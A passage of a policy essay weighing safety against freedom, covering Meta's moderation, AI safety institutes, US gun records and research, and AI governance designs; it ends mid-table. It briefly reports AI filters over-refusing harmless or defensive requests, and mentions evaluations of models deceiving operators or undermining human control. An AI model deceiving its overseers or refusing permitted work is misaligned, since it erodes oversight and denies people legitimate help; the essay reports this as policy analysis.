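Meta's replacement for fact-checkers started slowly. By September 2025, more than 70,000 volunteers had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6 percent of them. In April, the Oversight Board had complained that Meta announced the change hastily and published no assessment of its effect on human rights.

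Zuckerberg presented the change as a return to free expression and a defence against government pressure. He announced it thirteen days before Trump took office, and three weeks after the announcement Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension in 2021. These events don't prove that Trump caused the change, just as the meetings with Biden's officials didn't prove that those officials caused the earlier removals. But because Meta moderated more heavily under Biden than under Trump, both sides have reason to suspect government influence.

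### Is safety training censorship?

The same dispute reached AI with chatbots. Developers train them to avoid lies, insults and dangerous instructions, using rules that resemble a platform's rules on posts. In early 2024 Google's image generator drew America's founders and German soldiers of the 1940s as people of various races, because Google had tuned it to show diversity. Google apologised and stopped it from drawing people for several months. That May, Musk said that AI should not learn to say untrue things, "even if those things are politically incorrect". Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes his campaign to redefine "AI safety" as removing such guardrails.

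The case against safety training is stronger than the founders' portraits suggest. People increasingly ask chatbots what they once looked up in many places, and a few companies write the rules for the answers. Authors notice when a platform removes their posts, but users may not notice when a model leaves out a fact or an argument, so there may be nobody to complain. Officials could also pressure a handful of AI developers as privately as they pressured the platforms.

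Defenders reply that no neutral model exists underneath the training. A model trained only to predict internet text will repeat whatever is common there, and turning it into a useful assistant means choosing how it should answer. A refusal also doesn't silence the person who asked, who can write and publish the same thing elsewhere. On *Moody*'s reasoning, a law that forced a developer to change its model's opinions might itself violate free speech.

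The reply works well for instructions that help people kill. Refusing to explain how to make a virus more contagious doesn't favour any party's opinions. The reply works less well for disputed subjects such as immigration, where a slanted answer can mislead a user even though it breaks no law. Treating dangerous instructions and misleading answers as one problem helps neither side. Axios itself mentions accurate instructions for making bioweapons and wrong labels on poisonous mushrooms in the same sentence, but a developer who stopped a model from giving out the instructions would not have made its mushroom labels any more accurate.

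On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and its main example of a doctrine that distorts them is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only government purchases and says officials should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public. Guidance issued that December let companies show compliance largely by disclosing how they instruct and test their models.

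Any customer may decide what to buy, and disclosure is a fairly mild demand. But a company that sells one model to everyone has a reason to adjust it for everyone when its biggest customers are federal agencies. An official also has to decide which answers are neutral, and Missouri and Louisiana had accused the Biden administration of using that power. In *Moody* the Court objected when Texas claimed a similar power, though the government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator.

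### Two institutes with new names

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "For far too long," he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives no example of either. The institute had no power to regulate and tested models under voluntary agreements.

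Under the same statement, CAISI would still test models through voluntary agreements, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same. The statement did not list loss of control, though "such as" left room for it. Some attention to content remained, because CAISI was to look for "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' models. That July, the administration's AI plan told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

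Four months earlier, Britain had excluded bias and freedom of speech from the work of its renamed AI Security Institute. This was similar to Lutnick's choice, but the British government did not make his accusation of censorship. Ministers could tell critics in either camp that the institute had nothing to do with opinions, and it could go on studying weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

If narrowing protected this kind of work, it should have protected both institutes. The British one has continued to test models and publish the results, including the studies of open-weight models in 2026. The American one has struggled:

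- In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job four days after starting. Many people blamed the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, according to a letter by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published.
- The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July.
- By August the centre had stopped publishing its assessments, and Khanna complained that its findings on Chinese models' propaganda had disappeared too.
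- In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross.

By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people told reporters that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics feared that officials would soften or hide its findings.

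So a narrow remit was not enough. The British institute had more money and a government that wanted its results. Dropping bias as a subject may still have made it easier to work with Washington, and the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. But nothing suggests that ministers would have closed the British institute if it had kept working on bias. The clearest benefit is that opponents can no longer point to that work when they describe its tests for weapons as censorship.

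Britain gave up some useful work in exchange. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was alarmed at the loss of attention to bias, which can unintentionally deny people jobs or loans. Other regulators still enforce discrimination law, but they don't get the same early access to frontier models. The government also gave up a way of answering the critics. Its AI institute may not examine freedom of speech, so it can't test whether chatbots suppress lawful opinions. People who suspect that they do have to rely on the companies' word or each other's anecdotes.

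## Firearms: records, licences and the smart-gun mandate

Americans have argued about guns in terms of safety and freedom for much longer than about social media. Much of the argument concerns records. With a list of who owns which gun, the police could trace a murder weapon quickly, but a later government could use the same list to confiscate guns. Since 1986 Congress has tried to let the police trace guns without giving anyone such a list.

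### Why gun owners fear a list

The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear arms". Many people want guns for hunting or for protection against criminals, but the gun-rights movement also sees them as a guarantee against tyranny. On this view, officials behave better when they know that millions of citizens could resist them, even if nobody ever does. This is close to Pettit's idea of freedom, which depends on what the state could do with impunity, not on what it currently wants to do. A registry would weaken the guarantee, since a hostile government could use it to take the guns before doing anything else that people might resist. A gun owner can therefore accept that a registry would help solve murders and still oppose it.

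Critics doubt that rifles would deter a modern army. They also point out that people can use private guns to dominate others, as when a woman is afraid to leave a partner who has threatened to shoot her.

### Whether registration led to confiscation

Both sides cite Nazi Germany. Halbrook's *Arms in the Hands of Jews Are a Danger to Public Safety* (2009) uses police reports to show that the Nazis arrested Jews whose guns the earlier Weimar government had registered. According to the Independent Institute, which publicises Halbrook's book on the subject, the interior minister had ordered officials to keep the registration records away from "radical elements" a year before those radicals took power under Hitler.

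Harcourt (2004), in *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws*, tests the larger claim that the Nazis took away Germans' guns. The Nazi weapons law of 1938 loosened the Weimar rules for most Germans, while the regime disarmed Jews. Harcourt and Halbrook can both be right, because the German case supports the fear that officials will use a register against a minority but not the claim that dictators begin by disarming everyone. It also doesn't show that guns would have saved German Jews, who were less than 1 percent of the population.

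The cases from democracies are less dramatic but more useful. British pistol owners had needed a police certificate since 1920, but Parliament banned nearly all handguns only in 1997, after a man murdered sixteen children and their teacher in Dunblane. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, and bought back about 650,000 guns. Some Australian states had never registered ordinary rifles, so owners there faced registration and the ban at the same time. People still dispute how many lives the Australian laws saved. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* objects that a review described almost all the Australian studies as finding a benefit when some had found none.

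Other registers did not end in confiscation. Americans have had to register machine guns with the federal government since 1934. Congress stopped civilians from buying new ones in 1986 but let owners keep those already registered. Canada abolished its register of rifles and shotguns in 2012 and destroyed most of the records, although it banned about 1,500 gun models in 2020.

These cases suggest that a register makes a ban easier to enforce but seldom prompts one. In both Britain and Australia, a massacre prompted the ban. This may not reassure gun owners, who may be able to block a register but can't prevent the next massacre.

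### The ban on a federal registry

The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 still governs federal records. Under the U.S. Code's *Firearms* (2024), no new regulation may establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions", or make dealers send their sales records to a government facility. Dealers keep the records themselves. To trace a gun from a crime scene, investigators have to follow it from one business to the next:

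1. The police send the serial number to the ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms.
2. The ATF asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the gun, and the wholesaler which dealer did.
3. The dealer finds the sales form and names the first buyer.

The trail often stops there, because in many states the buyer can resell the gun privately without any record. Officials also can't search by a person's name to find out which guns they own.

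Congress added background checks in 1993. A licensed dealer must ask the FBI or a state agency whether the buyer is someone the law bars from having guns, such as a convicted felon. If the buyer isn't barred, the government must destroy its record of the check, apart from a reference number and a date. The FBI used to keep records of approved sales for up to 90 days to audit the system, but since 2004 it has had to destroy them within 24 hours.

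In 2016 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the ATF had broken the limits on records by keeping some it should have deleted. The conservative site Hot Air's *GAO report* (2016) attributed this to "sloppiness rather than malice". Someone who fears a registry might reply that the forbidden records existed either way. But an outside auditor was able to find them, which would not be possible with a secret list.

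### What investigators lost

The FBI sometimes learns after approving a sale that the buyer was not allowed to have a gun. GAO found that in four months of 2001, officials used records more than a day old to start over 100 retrievals of guns from such buyers. That is a small number beside the millions of checks the system handles each year, but each case involved someone the law considered too dangerous to have a gun. If the records had been destroyed the next day, officials would usually have lost the buyer's name before they could start a retrieval. GAO's *Gun Control* (2002) warned that this would harm law enforcement and public safety, and GAO repeated the warning after Congress required next-day destruction.

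Unfinished checks are a larger gap. If the FBI has no answer after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. Examiners can keep looking, but the system deletes checks still open after 88 days. That happened to about 1.3 million of almost 64 million checks between late 2002 and May 2013, according to government figures reported by NRA-ILA (2016), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. The man who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015 had bought his pistol after a delayed check, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*.

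Gun-control groups want the government to keep records of incomplete background checks until an examiner reaches a decision, as Giffords proposes in *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020). The NRA calls the three-day limit a "safety valve" because, without it, officials could stop a lawful sale by never finishing the check.

### New Jersey's smart-gun mandate

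A smart gun, or personalised handgun, fires only for an authorised user. The best-known model, the Armatix iP1, works only near a watch that sends it a radio signal. Such a gun could prevent a child who finds it from firing it, without requiring a register or confiscating anyone's guns. In principle, gun owners and safety campaigners could both have welcomed it.

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 was meant to create a market for personalised handguns, or smart guns. About three years after they first went on sale anywhere in the United States, dealers in New Jersey would be allowed to sell no other kind of handgun. Police guns were exempt, which raised the question of why ordinary owners should trust a device that officers did not have to use.

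Manufacturers already had reason to be nervous, because gun owners had boycotted Smith & Wesson after it agreed with the Clinton administration in 2000 to develop smart guns and change its sales practices. In 2014 a Maryland dealer announced that he would stock the iP1, but he received death threats and dropped the plan almost immediately. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) explains how the state's law had helped keep these guns out of shops across the country. Loretta Weinberg, the state senator who had sponsored the law, offered to repeal it if the NRA would promise not to obstruct smart guns, but the NRA made no such promise.

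Late that year New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 would not have triggered the mandate. NRA-ILA (2023) reports that the gun did not meet the law's definition because anyone could fire it as long as the watch was close enough. The opponents had fought off a gun that posed no legal threat to them, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

In July 2019 Governor Phil Murphy signed a replacement, which the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 101* (2019) describes.

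| | 2002 law | 2019 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the duty | A smart gun goes on sale anywhere in the country | A state commission approves a model for its list |
| What dealers must do | Sell only smart handguns | Offer at least one smart handgun |
| Other new handguns | Illegal to sell | Still legal |

Under New Jersey's 2002 law, the first sale of a smart gun anywhere in the country would have led to a ban on selling ordinary handguns in the state. People who didn't want smart guns could have ignored them without the law, but it gave anyone who wanted to protect ordinary handguns in New Jersey a reason to stop a stranger in Maryland from buying a smart gun. Manufacturers also risked much more than they stood to gain, since New Jersey has under 3 percent of the country's people, while a boycott could drive away customers everywhere.

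The mandate wasn't the only obstacle, since many owners doubted that the electronics would work in an emergency. In 2017 a hacker also showed he could fire the iP1 without the watch, using cheap magnets. In 2023, after New Jersey had repealed the mandate, the Colorado company Biofire began taking orders for a pistol that recognises its owner's face or fingerprint. The timing fits the theory that the mandate had held the market back, though better sensors may explain it equally well. The NRA still objects to the new law as a mandate, but dealers can now comply without giving up any product.

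### The loss of research money

Gun owners and campaigners had few studies to consult when they disagreed about what a rule would do. In 1996 Congress, at the NRA's urging, passed the Dickey Amendment, named after Arkansas Republican Jay Dickey. It forbade the CDC to spend injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also moved $2.6 million of the agency's budget, the amount the CDC had spent on gun research the year before, to other work.

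The gun-rights side is right that the amendment did not ban research. NRA-ILA (2018) notes that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more than $11 million on projects related to gun violence between 2014 and 2017. But CDC managers saw that Congress had taken away exactly what they had spent on the subject, and they largely left the field. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama asked for $10 million to revive the work, but Congress refused. Dickey later regretted the effect of his amendment and called for research to resume.

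In 2018 Congress clarified that the CDC could study gun violence, and at the end of 2019 it provided $25 million for the research, split between the CDC and the NIH. Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again for the first time* (2020) reports that this was half of what Democrats had sought. In The Blaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence*, Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said the agencies' bias would push researchers to compete in producing anti-gun results. In 2025 a House committee voted to end the funding, while its Senate counterpart voted with support from both parties to keep it (Giffords, *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs*, 2025; Giffords, *Senate Appropriators protect critical funding for gun violence prevention research*, 2025).

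### What the evidence supports on guns

In January, RAND, a research organisation in California, published the fifth edition of its review of gun policy studies (RAND, 2026). The review draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition, and grades the evidence for each effect of a law as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. The ratings below come from Napoletano (2026), *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*.

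| Measure | Rating for reducing deaths | What the state learns or takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to store guns away from children | Supportive, for deaths of children and adolescents | Nothing |
| Waiting period before a sale | Moderate, for gun suicides and all homicides | Nothing extra |
| Background check by a licensed dealer | Moderate, for gun homicides | A federal record it must destroy if it approves the sale |
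| Permit to purchase | Limited, for gun homicides and all homicides | The names of people who apply for permits |
| Removal order for a person in crisis | Limited, for gun suicides and all suicides | The guns, for a limited time |

The measures with the best evidence require no list of owners, which weakens the assumption that the strictest rule must save the most lives. Permits may still be useful, and RAND became more confident about them in the latest edition.

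Under a permit-to-purchase law, a buyer needs a licence before buying a gun, usually from the police. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) used data from 48 states from 1976 to 2022 to compare changes in homicide after a state passed a law with changes elsewhere in the same years. Gun homicides were 18.3 percent lower under permit laws, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 32 percent. Background checks on all sales, without a permit, made no detectable difference. Siegel suggests that permits work better because applicants have to deal with the police, who can check state records that a federal search may miss.

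Homicides without guns did not fall detectably under permit laws, which counts against the idea that those states were simply becoming more peaceful. But only seven states required permits for all guns, and in half of the states that adopted permit laws, gun homicide was already changing at a somewhat different rate from elsewhere before they did so.

Other researchers have focused on Connecticut, which adopted handgun licensing in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed it in 2007. They compare each state with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted mix of other states that had similar death rates before the change. An early study of Connecticut, which ended in 2005, found 40 percent fewer gun homicides. The Crime Prevention Research Center, which opposes most gun control, criticized the study for cherry-picking in a statement reposted in FOAC's *CPRC* (2015). *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale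 background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, followed the state to 2017 and did find a smaller reduction, of about 28 percent.

They also found a large rise in gun homicides in Missouri after the repeal. But Webster (2022), a co-author, reports that homicides without guns rose there too, by 18 percent. Repealing a gun licence requirement shouldn't increase homicides without guns, so something else was probably making Missouri more violent.

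About three-quarters of adults support licences for handgun buyers, according to *The Impact of Handgun Purchaser Licensing on Gun Violence* (Crifasi, McCourt and Webster, 2022). But the most committed opponents object to the licence itself, because a file of permit holders is already close to a list of gun owners.

**Removal orders.** In 22 states a judge can order someone to give up their guns temporarily because they seem likely to harm themselves or others. The police can ask for an order, and in many states so can relatives. A short emergency order can start before the person has been heard, and a hearing follows, usually within weeks. Supporters see this as a limited restriction on one person for a stated reason. Opponents object to taking the guns before the hearing. Many counties have declared themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries", where the police are less likely to seek orders.

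*Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* matched people under these orders with death records and estimated how many more would have died if they had kept their guns. Its two main estimates were one life saved for every 17 orders and one for every 23. The range depends on the assumed likelihood that a gun owner who attempts suicide would use a gun, which nobody can check directly. That likelihood matters because about 90 percent of attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with about half of hangings, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*.

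Studies of whole populations are less clear. *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* used records on 38 million Californian voters and found 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners, but the uncertainty range included no effect. Rochford and Ashok (2026), in *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence*, examined shootings in ten states. They found fewer shootings after the law in Rhode Island and Massachusetts and no change in four other states. They could not interpret the results for the remaining four.

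Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, estimated that extreme risk protection order laws prevented 675 gun suicides in four states, but this estimate is probably wrong. They multiplied a fall of 3.79 deaths per 100,000 by a population of 17.8 million. The average gun suicide rate in those states was only 2.1 per 100,000, or about 374 deaths a year, so the laws would have had to prevent far more deaths than normally occur. The fall was also statistically significant in only one of the years after the laws passed.

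In 2009 three people bought guns from the same New Hampshire shop within a week, and each died by suicide within hours of the purchase. The owner helped public health researchers write advice for dealers on spotting a customer in crisis and make posters for their shops. They did not ask for a new law, and similar projects have spread because gun owners help to run them. *Engaging stakeholders to develop a suicide prevention learning module* (Houtsma, Powers and colleagues, 2023) describes a lesson for firearm courses in Louisiana, written with the help of instructors.

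The research mainly shows that people will take part in firearm safety projects. Retailers in *Establishing Proof-of-Concept for the Feasibility and Implementation of a Point-of-Sale Firearm Safety* supported safety counselling at the counter but hesitated to judge which customers were suicidal. *Engaging suicide prevention and firearm stakeholders in developing a workshop* describes a New York workshop on safe storage that had 23 participants across four pilot sessions. It is still unclear whether such projects reduce suicides.

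Critics reject the whole body of research. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, points out that the foundation of Laura and John Arnold, whom he calls anti-gun, pays for RAND's project. Private money filled some of the gap that the Dickey Amendment left, and gun-rights groups distrust the results because of their funding. The funding doesn't explain RAND's ratings very well, since RAND finds only "limited" support for permits and removal orders, two of the main goals of the gun-control movement.

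*Reason* made a better argument in a 2022 article that called the research too weak to guide policy. *A Lack of Reason about RAND* (Hughes, 2026), written for a gun-control newsletter, disputes the article's main claims. RAND concedes part of the criticism, finding major gaps in research on defensive gun use and on hunting and recreation. Researchers therefore have much better measurements of the deaths that gun laws might prevent than of the benefits that owners might lose.

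### Heller and Bruen

Volokh's idea that an enforceable right could make people less afraid of modest rules was tested in practice from 26 June 2008. That day, in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence, and struck down Washington's handgun ban. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that constitutional rights take "certain policy choices off the table". He also called long-standing rules, such as the ban on felons having guns, presumptively lawful.

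If fear of confiscation was the main obstacle to moderate rules, they should then have become easier to pass. They did usually survive in court. The law professors Eric Ruben and Joseph Blocher counted more than a thousand challenges to gun laws up to early 2016 and found that about 9 percent succeeded.

In April 2013, four months after Sandy Hook, senators from both parties proposed background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Their bill threatened officials with up to 15 years in prison for building a registry. It received 54 votes and needed 60. The NRA opposed it and had publicised a Justice Department memo suggesting that universal checks would need gun registration to be effective. Neither *Heller* nor the bill's criminal penalty reassured opponents. They had some reason for doubt, because *Heller* was decided by one vote and the memo gave officials a motive to seek registration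 later.

Many states have dropped the permit requirement for carrying a concealed gun, and the Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* describes permitless carry as the most common kind of state carry law now. *Heller* may have encouraged gun-rights groups to ask for more.

In June 2022 Congress finally passed a modest law that funded removal orders and required closer checks on buyers under 21. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. The vote is weak evidence that *Heller* had eased fears about gun control, because it came a month after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, and the NRA opposed the bill.

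On the day the Senate voted, the Supreme Court decided *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. By six votes to three, it struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need before they could carry a handgun in public. It also changed the test for every other gun law, so that a government must now show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms, and judges may not weigh how many lives the law saves. The studies of permits and removal orders are therefore of little use in defending those measures in court.

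An appeals court soon used the new test to strike down the federal ban on guns for people under domestic violence restraining orders, even though RAND finds moderate evidence that such bans reduce killings of partners. The Supreme Court restored the ban in 2024 by eight votes to one, reasoning that early American law also let courts disarm people who threatened others. A panel of appeals judges struck down Maryland's handgun licence in 2023, and the full appeals court reinstated it the next year.

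The record since 2008 gives the theory little support. Gun-control supporters who had accepted *Heller* because it left room for moderate rules could reasonably see *Bruen* as a step down a slippery slope towards looser gun laws. A right reassures both sides only if each expects the courts to keep its scope roughly the same.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Gun records are a good guide to only some AI proposals. If a model provider had to check users' identities before helping with attack code, the company could keep the log, officials could ask about one incident at a time, and the law could require deletion after a fixed period. Barnett's chip registry could not work that way, because its purpose is to tell governments where all the chips are. But it would mostly list companies, which have less to fear from a police search than households do.

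Federal reviews of AI models set officials no deadline, unlike the three-day rule for gun background checks. Copying that rule exactly would be risky, since it let the Charleston murderer buy his gun before his check was finished, and a published model can't be retrieved. A deadline that officials could extend only by giving reasons to a judge would guard against both open-ended reviews and releases before a review is finished.

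A law on AI safeguards could easily repeat the smart-gun mistake. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that nobody can train out of an open-weight model. If a legislature required every developer to use such safeguards as soon as one existed, supporters of open weights, who now have good reason to help with that research, would have a reason to fear its success. A method that only half worked could also trigger a ban on models that people already rely on. Rules that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability create a different problem, because they tempt developers to avoid looking for that ability.

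The comparison between guns and AI is weakest on evidence. Guns killed 46,728 people in the United States in 2023, and researchers can compare states with different laws over decades. Even so, they needed 47 years of data to find an effect that might be as small as 2 percent. Researchers can't make such comparisons for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, or for a model that people in every state can download on the same day.

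Confiscation also works differently for AI. Australia could collect rifles, but a small model that someone has downloaded is harder to seize than a registered gun. People who rely on a company's servers can lose access much more easily, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

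## Rules and institutions that reduce the conflict

Two rules can prevent the same harm while restricting very different numbers of people, so it matters a good deal how legislators and companies design them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments can reduce the risks of AI with almost no harm to innovation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend very freely on experts, information and legal powers, so that officials could regulate competently if a serious danger appeared. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, are less hopeful, warning that there are "few free lunches". Their caution fits the designs in use so far, which reduce the conflict but usually shift some of the burden to someone else.

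### Thresholds that spare small developers

Vance worried in Paris about start-ups and graduate students, who can't afford the lawyers that a large company can. Legislators usually address this problem by exempting developers below a certain size, as California did in SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels.

| Developer | Who is included | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
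| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those who also have revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Let a licensed outside body assess their safety continuously |

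The bill was still in committee in September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows.

The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds every two years, but it could only raise them. That protects small developers from a later official who wants to extend the rules. It also means the department could not lower the thresholds to cover a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations. Such a model becomes more likely as training gets more efficient. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei pointed out that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so a distilled model could be very capable and still fall below the thresholds.

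The revenue test leaves another gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would have only the lightest duties, however advanced its models were.

Amodei would base the exemption on what a model can do, which tracks the danger better than size does. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is exempt, and a small developer may not be able to afford the test. Size is a crude measure, but a developer can check it from the start without help.

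The bill handles marginal risk more carefully. It doesn't count information from a model as a catastrophic risk if people can already find much the same information outside AI models. Leaving other AI models out of the comparison keeps the baseline from rising with each new model.

### Vetted access to stronger models

Hackers and the people who defend against them often ask a model the same questions, so a filter that stops one will stop the other. Hugging Face ran into this when closed models refused to help it analyse a break-in. Anthropic's solution is to offer one model in two versions. Its latest pair, which it announced in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, works like this:

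1. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology.
2. An organisation that works in cybersecurity or biomedical research may apply for Mythos.
3. If Anthropic approves, the organisation gets the same underlying model with fewer of those safeguards.
4. The model stays on servers that Anthropic controls, so the company can withdraw access later.

OpenAI has run a similar scheme for cybersecurity, called Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a whole team. The nearest precedent is the permit that some American states require to buy a handgun.

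The best evidence for this design is that it gave officials an alternative to a ban. They lifted the export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic added a stricter filter. That filter also blocked more harmless requests, so ordinary programmers bore part of the burden of keeping the model on sale. Leicht notes that this kind of filter can never satisfy officials about open-weight models, because users can train it out.

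Approved users lose some privacy through vetting, since the company has to keep a list of them. A deletion rule like the one for approved gun sales would limit the risk.

People without an institution behind them are the most likely to be left out. They include students, volunteers who maintain widely used software, and Gladstein's dissident, who can't safely prove her identity to anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, worry about poorly defended schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives chosen partners the company's strongest models to find and fix software flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but insufficient. A rural hospital may have nobody who could use Mythos, even with permission.

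Officials can also limit who gets access. Leicht reports that Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access through Glasswing and that the administration stopped it. Applicants would depend less on the company or the government if they had a right to be given reasons for a refusal and to appeal to an outside body, like the right Europeans have against social media platforms.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

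In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. On 16 September Sam Altman published *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, a short statement acknowledging that these principles conflict and explaining how OpenAI would choose between them.

Altman put freedom and privacy first for adults. He said ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, for example, and that conversations with it should be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer. He made an exception for threats to someone's life and plans for large-scale harm, which automated systems may pass to human reviewers. He put safety first for teenagers. ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide even in fiction, and OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents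 and the danger was imminent.

These rules depend on knowing who is a teenager. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software that estimates a person's age from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and how old their account is. If the software is unsure, the person gets the teenage version. An adult wrongly given that version can prove their age, usually with a selfie. Altman admitted that asking adults for identification would compromise their privacy but thought it was worthwhile. Many American states already require age checks on pornography sites, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025.

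A fairly accurate system can still inconvenience many adults. In an invented example, 10 percent of users are under 18, and the software identifies 90 percent of them but wrongly classifies 5 percent of adults as teenagers. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. Ten teenagers would still get the adult version. To let fewer teenagers through, OpenAI would have to ask more adults for proof of age.

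The policy also relies on parents being the right people to call. For most suicidal teenagers they probably are, but a teenager who is afraid of her parents loses a place where she could talk freely.

### Outside evaluators

A third-party evaluator could reassure people who don't trust AI companies to judge their own safety, as well as people who distrust the government and don't want its officials inside the companies. The nearest precedent is financial auditing, which has the well-known weakness that the client normally chooses and pays the auditor.

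Companies used to let evaluators test a model mainly just before release. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests come too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and a company's monitoring and procedures can matter as much as the model. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

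Anthropic and Altman both promised this kind of access in September 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving it to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material privately and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can remove confidential details.

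METR published its first results under the new terms on 5 November and partly disagreed with Anthropic in one of them. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic was evidently willing to let METR publish an unwelcome judgment.

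However, outsiders can't check that judgment properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers this and to state whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it.

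OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, examining among other things whether training encourages models to undermine human control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to.

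The FRONTIER Act would make outside assessment compulsory for the very large developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* sees the closest model in an Illinois bill that requires independent audits. The federal version would work in stages:

1. The Commerce Department licenses a verifier after checking its methods and its independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
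3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the department and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to respond to any recommended correction, and the verifier has another seven to judge the response.
5. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The three arrangements differ in what the public gets to read.

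| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
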